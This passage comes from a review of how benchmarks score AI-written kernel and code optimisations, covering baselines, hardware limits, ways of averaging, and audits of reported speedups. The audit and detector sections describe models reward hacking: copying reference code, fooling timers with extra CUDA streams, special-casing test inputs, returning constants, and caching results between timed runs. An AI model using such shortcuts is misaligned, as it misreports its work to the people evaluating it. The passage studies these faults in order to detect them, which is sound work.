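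The choice of baseline also changes how models compare. On fast_1.2, Dr. Kernel-14B scores close to GPT-5 against ordinary PyTorch but only about half as high as GPT-5 against compiled PyTorch. The second comparison is based on few kernels. With eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, a score of 1.9% is about 15 kernels, which may come from only two or three tasks.

The baseline matters even more for judging what reinforcement learning added. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6% to 20.0% at fast_1.2 against ordinary PyTorch, a gain of 14.4 points. Liu and colleagues do not give the earlier model's score against compiled PyTorch, but the trained model scored 0.8%, so the gain there was at most 0.8 points.

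Liu and colleagues take a more favourable view, arguing that beating compiled PyTorch is a meaningful result because trivial changes that narrowly beat eager mode rarely beat the compiler. The fast_1 column supports this argument, since the trained models stay level with GPT-5 and Claude there. But compiled PyTorch can be beaten on most tasks. CUDA Agent, a much larger model that takes many more turns per task, beat it on 96.8% of KernelBench.

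The table of results against compiled PyTorch must contain a mistake. On Level 1, it lists the 8-billion-parameter model at 1.5% for fast_1.5 and 8.4% for fast_2, but a fast_p score cannot increase as p rises. The 8.4% is probably a copying error, since it matches the model's score against ordinary PyTorch.

A kernel may have to replace software other than PyTorch. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 operations from three sources: 110 from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models, and 50 from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix arithmetic. An agent called AKO4all, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 1.00× against PyTorch, 1.62× against vLLM and 0.61× against cuBLAS. The overall figure of 0.97× doesn't show this spread, which the baselines alone may not explain because the operations also differ.

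### Measuring from the hardware limit

Software baselines improve with each release, so a 2× speedup over one year's baseline may shrink when measured against the next year's. SOL-ExecBench, which Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA published in March 2026, therefore compares a kernel's running time with the shortest time the chip could allow, which NVIDIA's engineers call the speed of light. To create the tasks, a language model split 124 AI models into 7,400 fragments, of which 235 remained after sampling and several rounds of checks. The tasks cover both training and inference, and some need number formats that only recent chips support.

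A tool called SOLAR calculates the limit in three steps. It runs the PyTorch program and records each operation and the size of its inputs and outputs. It then rewrites the operations in a standard notation that shows how much arithmetic each one needs. Finally, it compares the work with the capacity of the chip, NVIDIA's B200:

t_sol = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second)

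The formula takes the larger time because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the minimum runtime. SOLAR also assumes ideal fusion, in which the GPU never writes intermediate results to main memory and reads them back.

One task multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It has to move about 126 MB of data and perform some 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. The B200's memory can move 8 TB per second, so moving the data takes about 16 microseconds. SOLAR calculates a minimum runtime of 60 microseconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and faster memory access would not lower that minimum.

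This limit applies to the calculation in the PyTorch program, so a kernel that gets the same result with less work can run faster than the limit. SOLAR uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values. For the diagonal-matrix task from KernelBench, its limit would therefore probably include all the multiplications by zero, which a good kernel skips. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to check both the kernel and how the limit was calculated. The limit can also be faster than the chip can actually run, because a chip slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power.

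### A score for the remaining gap

SOL-ExecBench combines the limit with a software baseline. If t_b is the baseline's time and t_k is the new kernel's time, then

score = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol))

A kernel at the limit scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and scores for very slow kernels approach 0. A wrong kernel scores 0. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all tasks.

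For example, two kernels might both have a baseline of 100 microseconds. Kernel A has a limit of 20 microseconds and runs in 40, so its score is 80 / (20 + 80) = 0.80. Kernel B has a limit of 90 microseconds and runs in 92, so its score is 10 / (2 + 10) = 0.83. Kernel B scores higher, even though its speedup is only 1.09× and kernel A's is 2.5×, because kernel B runs close to its limit while kernel A still takes twice its limit.

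Which kernel is better depends on the purpose. Someone paying for computing time would prefer kernel A, which saves 60 microseconds per run instead of 8. An engineer deciding where to work next would also choose kernel A, because it could still be made 20 microseconds faster.

The score is also more sensitive to timing errors when the baseline is already close to the limit. If both kernels measured 2 microseconds slower, kernel A's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.78, but kernel B's would drop from 0.83 to 0.71. (NVIDIA's harness fixes the chip's clock speed and averages many runs to keep such errors small.)

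Lin and colleagues' score still depends on t_b, which they plan to update as better kernels appear, even though they present the fixed hardware limit as an alternative to changing software baselines. Their agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732 when plain PyTorch was the baseline. Those solutions then became the new baseline, so they now score 0.5 by definition. Anyone comparing scores from different releases needs to know which baseline each one used.

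To support the score, they show that it correlates at 0.98 with the share of possible time savings that a kernel achieves, compared with 0.81 for speedup. This is weak support, because the score and that share are calculated from the same three times and should agree closely. They also report that kernels with a 3× speedup achieved anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the possible savings. The lower figure is impossible for a single timing, because a kernel that runs three times as fast has removed two thirds of the original time, which must be at least two thirds of the possible savings.

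They also found almost no relationship between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the minimum possible runtime. The correlation was 0.10 across all tasks and input sizes, and some kernels ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum.

### Comparing patches with an expert's

Large software projects rarely have a calculable limit on speed, or a pool of human solutions like the one Chambon and colleagues used for ranking. But open-source projects keep a record of every change, including those programmers made to speed up the code. GSO and SWE-fficiency turn such changes into tasks. An AI agent receives the project as it was before the change, along with a slow workload, and tries to match the expert's speedup.

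For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search project histories for likely speed improvements and write performance tests for them. They ran each test on the code before and after the expert's change, kept the changes that clearly helped on several tests, and reviewed the results by hand. This produced 102 tasks from 10 projects. In about 60% of the tasks, the expert edited code in a language other than Python, such as C.

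The agent sees one performance test, and others are hidden. For each test, the researchers divide the running time of the expert's version by that of the agent's version. The agent succeeds if its code is correct and the average of these ratios is at least 0.95. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. The team looked for code changes that mentioned performance, left the project's tests alone and altered code that at least one existing test runs. They wrote a workload by hand for each change and kept the task only if the change's speedup on that workload was more than twice the normal variation in timing. The project's own tests check correctness.

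SWE-fficiency has no hidden workloads, so the agent can see the exact script that will determine its score and may write a patch that is fast only on that script's data. In GSO, such a patch would also have to do well on the hidden tests.

The two benchmarks also treat partial success differently. GSO gives no credit for reaching 90% of the expert's speed and no extra credit for doubling it. SWE-fficiency uses a continuous measure:

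speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

In one pandas task, the library was converting values into slow general-purpose Python objects whenever it compared two columns. The expert removed the conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that works only when no values are missing, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast. The ratio of the model's speedup to the expert's was 0.11.

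The ratio of the model's speedup to the expert's can also exceed 1. In another pandas task, the expert's speedup was 1.38× and GPT-5 mini's was 1.98×, a ratio of 1.43. The expert's change is therefore a target that models can beat, in some tasks easily.

### Scores since release

When GSO came out in 2025, no model matched the expert on 5% of tasks. The best model, Claude 4, produced correct patches 70% of the time, so most of its failures were working programs that were slower than the expert's. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had become the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO. In July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*, a collection of benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.7 first with 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%. It had no results for later models.

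Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differ by four tasks, too few to show which is better. Measurement also adds uncertainty. Stanford AIMS Lab lists GPT-5.1 at 15.1%, but Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, got 20.6% when they ran the benchmark's published patches for that model on their own machines.

Changing the harness can change the score more than switching to a new model. Deng and colleagues built a harness that measures where a program spends its time, gives the model a summary and asks it to keep optimizing after its first working patch. After they excluded suspected cheating, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks with this harness, up from 19.6% with a standard one. On a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, the share rose from 26% to 74%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a comparison meant to show the effect of training has to use the same harness.

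These results also put both benchmarks on the same scale. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower GSO scores to the hidden tests, which a patch tuned to the visible workload may not speed up. But the tasks also differ. Experts edited non-Python code in 59% of GSO tasks but only 12% of the SWE-fficiency sample, and GPT-5.1 did worse on tasks with such edits.

When SWE-fficiency was released in November 2025, 81% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patches were correct, but the model's overall score was 0.041, or 4.1% of the expert speedup. GPT-5 led with 0.150. In the 2026 version of the benchmark's paper, Claude 4.5 Opus leads with 0.225. The SWE-fficiency page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists only MiniMax M3, with a score of 0.348.

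Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patches were correct and faster than the expert's on 33% of tasks, and correct and faster than the original code on another 44%. Its score was only 4.1%, mostly because of how the benchmark averages its tasks.

### Four ways to average four speedups

Suppose a model tries to optimize four programs and the speedups are 10×, 1×, 0.5× and 0.5×, so the last two run at half their original speed.

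| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 3.0 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of 10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.26 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/10 + 1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.5) | 0.78 |
| Median | midpoint of 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 |

Depending on which average is used, the model tripled the speed, increased it by a quarter or reduced it. If each of the four programs originally took one second, their total running time rises from 4 seconds to 5.1, and the harmonic mean equals this ratio, 4 / 5.1. But if the first program originally took 100 seconds and the others one second each, the total falls from 103 seconds to 15, a speedup of 6.9×. The time a model saves depends on how long people spend running each program, which no average of the speedups alone can show.

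The arithmetic mean is the easiest to inflate, because a single huge speedup can hide many slowdowns. The median ignores extreme values even when they are real, so raising one task's speedup from 10× to 1,000× would not change a median of 0.75×. The geometric mean treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite, so 2× and 0.5× average to 1×. If two models are tested on the same tasks, the ratio between their geometric means stays the same whichever baseline the researchers choose.

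Large outliers can still distort a geometric mean. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, but the harmonic mean is 0.2. They saw agents write such patches, with a fast path for particular inputs, so they use the harmonic mean to combine the speedups of the tests within each task.

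The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because one very low value can pull it close to zero. SWE-fficiency uses it across tasks and gives a failed patch the ratio that unchanged code would get, which is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Suppose the expert achieved speedups of 1,000× and 2× on two tasks, and an agent fails the first and matches the expert on the second. The agent's ratios are 0.001 and 1, and their harmonic mean is about 0.002.

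The agent scores much higher on the same results if one averages each set of speedups before comparing them. The agent's speedups of 1× and 2× have a harmonic mean of 1.33, and the expert's speedups of 1,000× and 2× have a harmonic mean of 3.99, so the agent achieves 33% of the expert's speedup instead of 0.2%. Both calculations are valid, but they assume different workloads. The 33% applies if the two tasks originally took equal time. The 0.2% applies if they take equal time after the expert's changes, which means the first task originally took 500 times as long as the second.

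The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000×. An agent that failed this task and matched the expert on the other 497 would score 0.002 under the original rule. The 2026 version sets a minimum of 0.001 for a failed task's ratio, which would raise that agent's score to 0.33. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.041 to 0.116 between the two versions, although the shares of its patches that failed, helped or beat the expert stayed the same. The new rule probably accounts for most of that rise.

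Ma and colleagues chose a ratio rather than the share of tasks solved because a ratio can keep rising after models match human experts. That is an advantage, but Deng and colleagues object that a few outliers can skew the average, and they use GSO's 95% rule for both benchmarks instead. The objection seems right for readers who want to know how often a model does well. Publishing the ratio for every task would show this and also track progress beyond expert level.

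### How failures should count

Leaving failures out of an average rewards models that solve only easy tasks. Suppose model A solves one task out of four, with a 4× speedup, and model B solves all four, with speedups of 4×, 1.5×, 1.5× and 1.5×. The geometric mean over solved tasks is 4.0 for model A and 1.9 for model B, even though model B did at least as well on every task.

On KernelGenBench's PyTorch operations, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% with one attempt each and 62% with five, but its average speedup fell from 0.90× to 0.79×. The average includes only solved operations, and the additional ones were probably harder to speed up. Zang and colleagues warn readers not to rank methods by these speedups. A fair comparison of average speedups would use only the operations that both methods solved, and report the share each method solved separately.

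When tests can catch the failure and the user still has the old program, the most realistic choice is to count the failure as a speedup of 1×, as Wei and colleagues do for assembly. Model A's geometric mean then falls to 1.4, while model B's stays at 1.9. This method gives too much credit when a failure could go unnoticed, since a wrong result in a payroll system does more harm than a slow one.

Counting failures as zero is stricter and suits tasks with no existing code to fall back on, such as writing a kernel for a new chip. It works with an arithmetic mean or a bounded score like SOL-ExecBench's, but not with a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Scores such as fast_p and Opt@1 avoid this problem by counting both wrong and slow programs as failures, but they need to be reported with a correctness rate because they don't distinguish between the two.

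### What each baseline can establish

A kernel that beats ordinary PyTorch would save time for someone who runs PyTorch without its compiler, but the compiler might have achieved the same speedup. Beating compiled PyTorch shows that the model found an improvement that version of the compiler missed on the chip tested, although a specialised library may still be faster.

When a kernel's runtime is close to the hardware limit, the same calculation cannot be made much faster on the same chip. Another algorithm might still need less work. If the baseline was already near the limit, the kernel may have saved very little time.

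A model that matches the speedup from an expert's patch has equaled a change that a real project accepted, at least on the tested workloads. But the expert may have stopped at an easy improvement, and the model may have seen the expert's patch during training because these changes are public.

The most important baseline for a claim about reinforcement learning is the same model before that training, tested on the same tasks with the same harness and scoring rule. Testing both versions against a strong software baseline as well as a weak one would show whether a gain like Dr. Kernel's 14.4 points remains when the compiler is switched on.

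## Audits of reported speedups

Several groups have re-examined programs that a grader had marked as correct and fast, and found three kinds of error. Some programs were wrong but passed because the tests were weak. Some ran no faster than before, but the timer recorded a speedup. Others were correct on the test inputs, but their speed or correctness depended on those inputs.

### Faults found during training

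In early experiments, Baronio and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that often collected reward without writing a kernel. Some of its programs copied the PyTorch reference. Others inherited the reference's method, so running them ran the reference code. The output was correct because the reference code had produced it, and the speedup was about 1×. Under the reward later used for Kevin (0.3 plus the speedup), such a program would earn about 1.3.

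Training reinforces these programs most strongly when the model cannot yet do the real task. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other copies the reference, earning a reward of 1.3. GRPO then gives the copy an advantage of +3.87. If seven of the other attempts were working kernels that also earned 1.3, the copy and the working kernels would each get an advantage of only +1. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B.

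The stronger model still showed the same lazy optimisation as Dr. Kernel. It wrote kernels for simple operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. This rule is stricter than Dr. Kernel's check that at least one of the model's kernels runs, and it forbids some sensible uses of PyTorch.

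Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to create additional CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU. The grader measured an 18× speedup although the computation was no faster, because a timer that follows only one queue can stop while another is still working. A grader can prevent this by waiting for every queue to finish before it stops the clock.

A fault like this can also make training penalise correct kernels. If 15 correct kernels match PyTorch's speed and one is falsely credited with an 18× speedup, GRPO gives that one an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. The model only has to produce the faulty pattern once by chance for the update to make it more likely. Li and colleagues warn that people often have to inspect the code carefully to notice such behaviour.

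### Wrong kernels that pass

Outside audits started with the correctness tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for benchmarks that test AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had flaws in how they judged results, and seven had flaws in their tasks. KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

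They blame KernelBench's fuzz testing, which checks kernels on random inputs. Such tests need to cover different ranges of values and memory layouts, and the inputs have to affect the output. Random negative numbers, for example, are useless for testing ReLU, because it turns them all into zero. KernelBench also left the reference implementation's answers in GPU memory, where a kernel could read them by accessing memory beyond its own data.

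Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that the estimated 31-point overstatement applies to Level 1, which covers single operations, and comes from test cases that a language model wrote. Generated tests can be wrong, as Chambon and colleagues found with contest problems, so the true overstatement could be smaller. It may also differ on the other levels.

Zhang and colleagues found a wrong kernel in their own tests. KernelBench checks ReLU on numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input untouched if its dimensions match those in the test, and otherwise runs a proper ReLU kernel. The grader accepted it and reported a 374× speedup. Testing with different dimensions would not expose the error, because the program would then compute ReLU correctly. Checking a thousand random inputs instead of five, as Li and colleagues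 do, would also miss it if all the inputs were positive.

Some wrong kernels are ordinary mistakes. Another of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This method needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose most of the accurate digits when those two numbers are large and nearly equal. The kernel passed on the standard inputs, with an error below 0.0001. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by three, the largest error was 0.236.

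### Tasks that need almost no work

A kernel can also get a huge speedup because the task is badly designed. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, had several language models write kernels for KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks, then repeatedly improve the best ones. They did not train the models, but selecting the fastest of many attempts favours measurement errors, as reinforcement learning does. The average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49× when they removed the tasks they considered flawed.

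One of those tasks runs a 3D convolution, averages the result to a single number at each position, and applies softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a list with one number always gives 1, whatever the convolution produces. A kernel that used this constant was 124 times as fast as PyTorch. No correctness test could reject it, because its output is right for every ordinary input.

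Lange and colleagues looked for such tasks with five filters. Four examined the outputs and removed, for example, tasks whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero or hardly changed when the inputs did. If every correct output is close to zero, a grader that allows small errors may accept a kernel that returns only zeros. The fifth filter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether the PyTorch program was needlessly slow.

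The filters removed 88 of the 200 tasks, about 60 of them only because of Claude's judgement. These included the diagonal-matrix task on which Li and colleagues reported a 64× speedup. That kernel is correct and faster than the program it replaces, but a programmer could get most of the gain by writing the PyTorch version sensibly. The drop from 3.13× to 1.49× therefore reflects the removal of both false speedups and real ones over weak baselines, so it does not measure how much of the original figure was false.

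Other reviewers have differed on which tasks to exclude. Lange and colleagues cite an earlier review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed only three, whose outputs are always zero. GPT-5.5 had detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Lange and colleagues also exclude a GELU activation function because its baseline is inefficient, while Zhang and colleagues present GPT-5.5's 8.5× speedup on it as a good example of genuine optimisation. GPT-5.5's kernel fuses seven operations that PyTorch runs separately, so excluding the task seems too strict.

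### Hidden inputs and a faster baseline

Zhang and colleagues kept 247 tasks and tested seven models, with five attempts per task and no feedback between attempts. They counted the fastest correct kernel for each task. They made two changes to the standard KernelBench procedure.

The first change was to check each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and to require it to pass all four checks. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures, including the ReLU program's. The other change was to let the PyTorch baseline use TF32, the faster but less precise number format that CUDA Agent had switched to on one of its tasks. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code.

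GPT-5.5's kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43× under the standard procedure. With both changes, the mean fell to 0.88×, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. GPT-5.5 still produced a correct kernel for 98.4% of tasks and one faster than PyTorch for 53%. The other models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×, and none exceeded 1× at any level.

Most of the drop came from enabling TF32 in the baseline. On Level 2, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85×. The hidden inputs mattered more on Level 1, where they cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then cut it to 0.90×. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplications and convolutions but not simple operations such as ReLU, where shortcuts are easiest to write.

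The TF32 change corrects a weak baseline, but a kernel that is slower than the new baseline is not necessarily the result of cheating. It may have been written in full precision to match a full-precision program, and it is now compared with a baseline that rounds more coarsely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their change penalises kernels that use NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. They also repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, and asked the models to optimise for it. GPT-5.5 then averaged a 1.63× speedup on Level 2, although only 84.5% of tasks had a correct kernel.

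The conclusion that no model beats PyTorch on average at any level depends on the allowed rounding error as well as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.001 because adding numbers in a different order can produce errors above KernelBench's usual 0.0001. Under the stricter limit, GPT-5.5 would have averaged 1.25× on Level 1 instead of 0.90×, but with correct kernels for 83% of tasks instead of 99%. The stricter limit mostly removes tasks that add up many numbers, where GPT-5.5's kernels tend to be slow.

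These audits also do not show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is false. Zhang and colleagues tested general models and did not score any model before and after kernel training. A fault that inflated both scores equally would not change the difference between them, but training can teach a model to exploit the fault more often.

### The kernels that were still faster

Zhang and colleagues then examined 453 kernels that had passed all four input tests and still beat the TF32 baseline. They used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to check whether each kernel did the same computation as the reference. The models agreed in approving 405 kernels and flagging six. The researchers reviewed those six by hand and judged two to be legitimate and four, or 0.9% of the 453, to be hacks.

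One of the four, a kernel by Kimi K2.6, calculates a loss by comparing a table of predictions with a list of targets, but it matches the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. Because the loss is an average over about a billion random entries, the wrong answer is within the allowed 0.001 of the right one. All four hidden versions of the inputs are equally random, so none revealed the mistake, and the kernel kept its 8.3× speedup.

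The 0.9% figure is probably too low, because requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses any error that only one of them flags. Claude alone flagged another eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those gives 12 wrong kernels, or 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 more, mostly for unusual cases such as inputs that contain invalid numbers. Counting all of these too would raise the share to about 10%.

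Both judges were also among the models under test, so they sometimes judged their own kernels. The researchers describe no manual check of the 405 kernels that both approved, so the rate of missed errors is unknown. The audit covered only five of the seven models, and the published scores of all seven imply about 770 faster kernels. Hidden inputs test only a kernel's output, so they cannot reveal a false timing.

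To fix the four cases, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models write the kernels again. The new versions did not contain the same shortcuts. This is encouraging, but four tasks are very few, and the method may protect less during reinforcement learning, because a kernel that happens to suit the test inputs would still earn a higher reward even if the prompt never mentioned them.

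### Shortcuts in larger programs

Whole programs have more places where a shortcut can go unnoticed. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 slow C programs, typically about 15,000 lines long, and asked them to make each one faster without changing what it does. They tested seven combinations of a language model and a harness. After hidden correctness tests, an automated screen flagged suspicious results, and an expert reviewed the code and the record of the agent's work.

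The review found seven invalid results, with reported speedups as high as 493×. In some, the program produced the expected answers without doing the required work. In another, the agent had replaced a build artifact. One agent studied how the validation program called the code and tailored the code to those calls. The researchers discarded these results, added explicit rules to the task descriptions and ran the agents again. One new rule requires a lookup function to return values the program has stored rather than compute them from the keys.

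The reruns show that agents with invalid speedups can differ widely in ability. On a task that required solving systems of equations, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had both used the same shortcut, producing answers without solving the equations. Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 reached 13.1×, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 1.0×. Scoring both as zero for cheating would have concealed this difference. However, the rerun gave these agents a second attempt with different instructions, so their final scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

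Cui and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so luck may explain many of the smaller differences between agents. They also relied on a single expert for the suspicious cases and did not audit every result. A shortcut that raised a reported speedup from 2× to 3× would probably have attracted less attention than one that raised it to 493×.

### Two detectors for cheating

Reading every patch by hand is slow, so GSO and SWE-fficiency use automatic detectors. GSO uses a language model to judge whether a patch is a real optimisation. SWE-fficiency's detector looks for code that inspects which function called it, because such code can behave differently during correctness tests and timing. Deng and colleagues compared the two detectors and found that SWE-fficiency's, used alone, missed the most common kind of cheating, storing results between timed runs.

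SWE-fficiency runs the same workload many times in a loop to get a steadier measurement. Suppose an operation takes one second and the loop runs it 100 times. If a patch saves the first result and each later run fetches it in 0.001 seconds, the average falls to about 0.011 seconds. The benchmark then reports a 91× speedup, even though the operation still takes one second the first time it runs.

Deng and colleagues tested an agent that received only its measured time as feedback. It matched the human expert on 62 of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, but GSO's judge flagged 18 of those patches, leaving 44 valid solutions. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or kept some other state between runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with feedback that timed only the first run. The agent matched the expert on 49 tasks, with three patches flagged, leaving 46 valid solutions. This small change to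 the timer removed most of the cheating and left the number of valid solutions about the same.

GSO's judge was better at finding stored results, but SWE-fficiency's detector remains useful for the one trick it targets, so Deng and colleagues combined them. They also reviewed every flagged patch by hand, which guards against false positives but does not reveal cheating that both detectors missed.

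The audits offer two explanations of which models cheat most. Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking appears when a task is too hard for the model. Some of Deng and colleagues' results fit this. Using the same harness on GSO, the weaker Kimi K2 produced ten patches that matched the expert, of which the detectors rejected six, compared with one of 21 for GPT-5.1. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, one of their strongest models, and suggest that capable models search more widely and so find more gaps. Both could be true, because a weak model may have no other way to score, while a strong one may find shortcuts that a weak one would miss. Neither study was designed to measure how cheating changes with ability.

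### Where legitimate specialisation ends

Fitting code to its expected inputs is often good engineering. One of the six kernels that both judges flagged had a loop that always runs 64 times, because the network in the task has 64 channels. A fixed count lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If there were more than 64 channels, the kernel would silently ignore the extra ones. The judges called this a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them because CUDA programmers routinely do the same.

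The hidden tests in these audits change the input's values but keep its dimensions, because the dimensions of a deployed network are usually fixed while the values change every time it runs. A kernel may therefore rely on having 64 channels, but not on every number being positive. In some cases, a formal proof could go further and cover every value at those dimensions.

Lange and colleagues want kernels that work well at more than one size, so they optimised kernels for one size and timed them at others. Kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer lost speed at the new sizes, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The loss matters to someone who wants a general library, but much less to a company that runs one network at one size. A speedup measured at a single size is valid for that size, and should be reported with it.

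A kernel's correctness and its speed can depend on the inputs in different ways, and the auditors sometimes confuse the two. Another kernel that Zhang and colleagues count as a genuine hack calculates running products: the first number, the first two multiplied together, and so on. With 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small to represent after about 150 steps and is rounded to zero. The kernel stops there and leaves the remaining results at zero.

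The kernel gives correct results for all ordinary inputs. The published code stops early only once the product is zero, and zero multiplied by any ordinary number is still zero. Claude was therefore wrong to say that the kernel would give wrong results for larger numbers, and GPT-5.5 correctly limited its objection to infinities and invalid numbers. The 4.3× speedup, however, depends on the test data. It would shrink or disappear on data whose products do not reach zero, so it should not count as a general speedup.

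For larger programs, Cui and colleagues propose counting a speedup only if the method still works when the workload or the validation data changes. They accept that the right answer depends on the purpose, because tuning a program to one fixed workload can be what its owner needs. For example, if a website displays the same table thousands of times, saving the finished table is a sensible optimisation. SWE-fficiency repeats runs only to make the timing more reliable, so saving the result there saves a user no time on the first request.

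## Tests for memorised answers

A fast program copied from memory can pass every check in an audit, and reinforcement learning can raise a score by making such copies more frequent. Suppose a model saw a fast solution to a contest problem during pretraining, its initial training on a large collection of text and code, but reproduces it in only 10% of attempts. Further training could raise that rate, and with it pass@1 on the problem, to 90% without the model learning anything new about optimisation.

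Reinforcement learning can make a model produce memorised solutions more often even when the test problems are kept out of the training tasks. Training on other problems can change how the model responds in general, such as how it lays out an answer, and this can bring out solutions it had already memorised. If a test problem is also a training task, the reward reinforces the memorised solution directly.

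### Gains from random rewards

The main evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers trained models with rewards that did not depend on whether answers were right. Shao and colleagues first reported gains from such rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

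In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GRPO. One run rewarded each attempt at random with 50% probability, and another rewarded only attempts that matched a common wrong answer. Both rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or lost accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from adapting to the prompt format rather than from better mathematics or memorised answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 50.6% of the problems correctly in the standard chat format and 72.2% as plain text. Wu and colleagues found that the trained model's score mostly rose towards the higher figure. They interpret this as recall, but a model that had only adapted to the format would show the same rise.

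### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu and colleagues tested directly for memorised problems by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and letting it continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

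The table gives the results in per cent. The May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench is a control because it came out after Qwen2.5.

| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer from 60% of the problem | Correct answer from the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
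| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The exact reproductions are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on mathematical skill. The answers are harder to compare, since this Llama model could hardly solve the problems even when given the full text. Its instruction-trained version is a fairer comparison. Shortening the problems reduced that version's score from 43.6% to 15.0%, about a third of the original, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its score.

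### Arithmetic written after the model

The partial-prompt test shows that Qwen had memorised many of the problems, but it does not show that training raised its score by drawing on that memory. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The researchers trained on 700 expressions with a fixed number of steps (five in one experiment, ten in another) and tested on 300 more.

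The answers are long decimals, so a pass/fail reward would almost always be zero. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the reward was instead

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.4 when the truth is 100 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or about 0.80.

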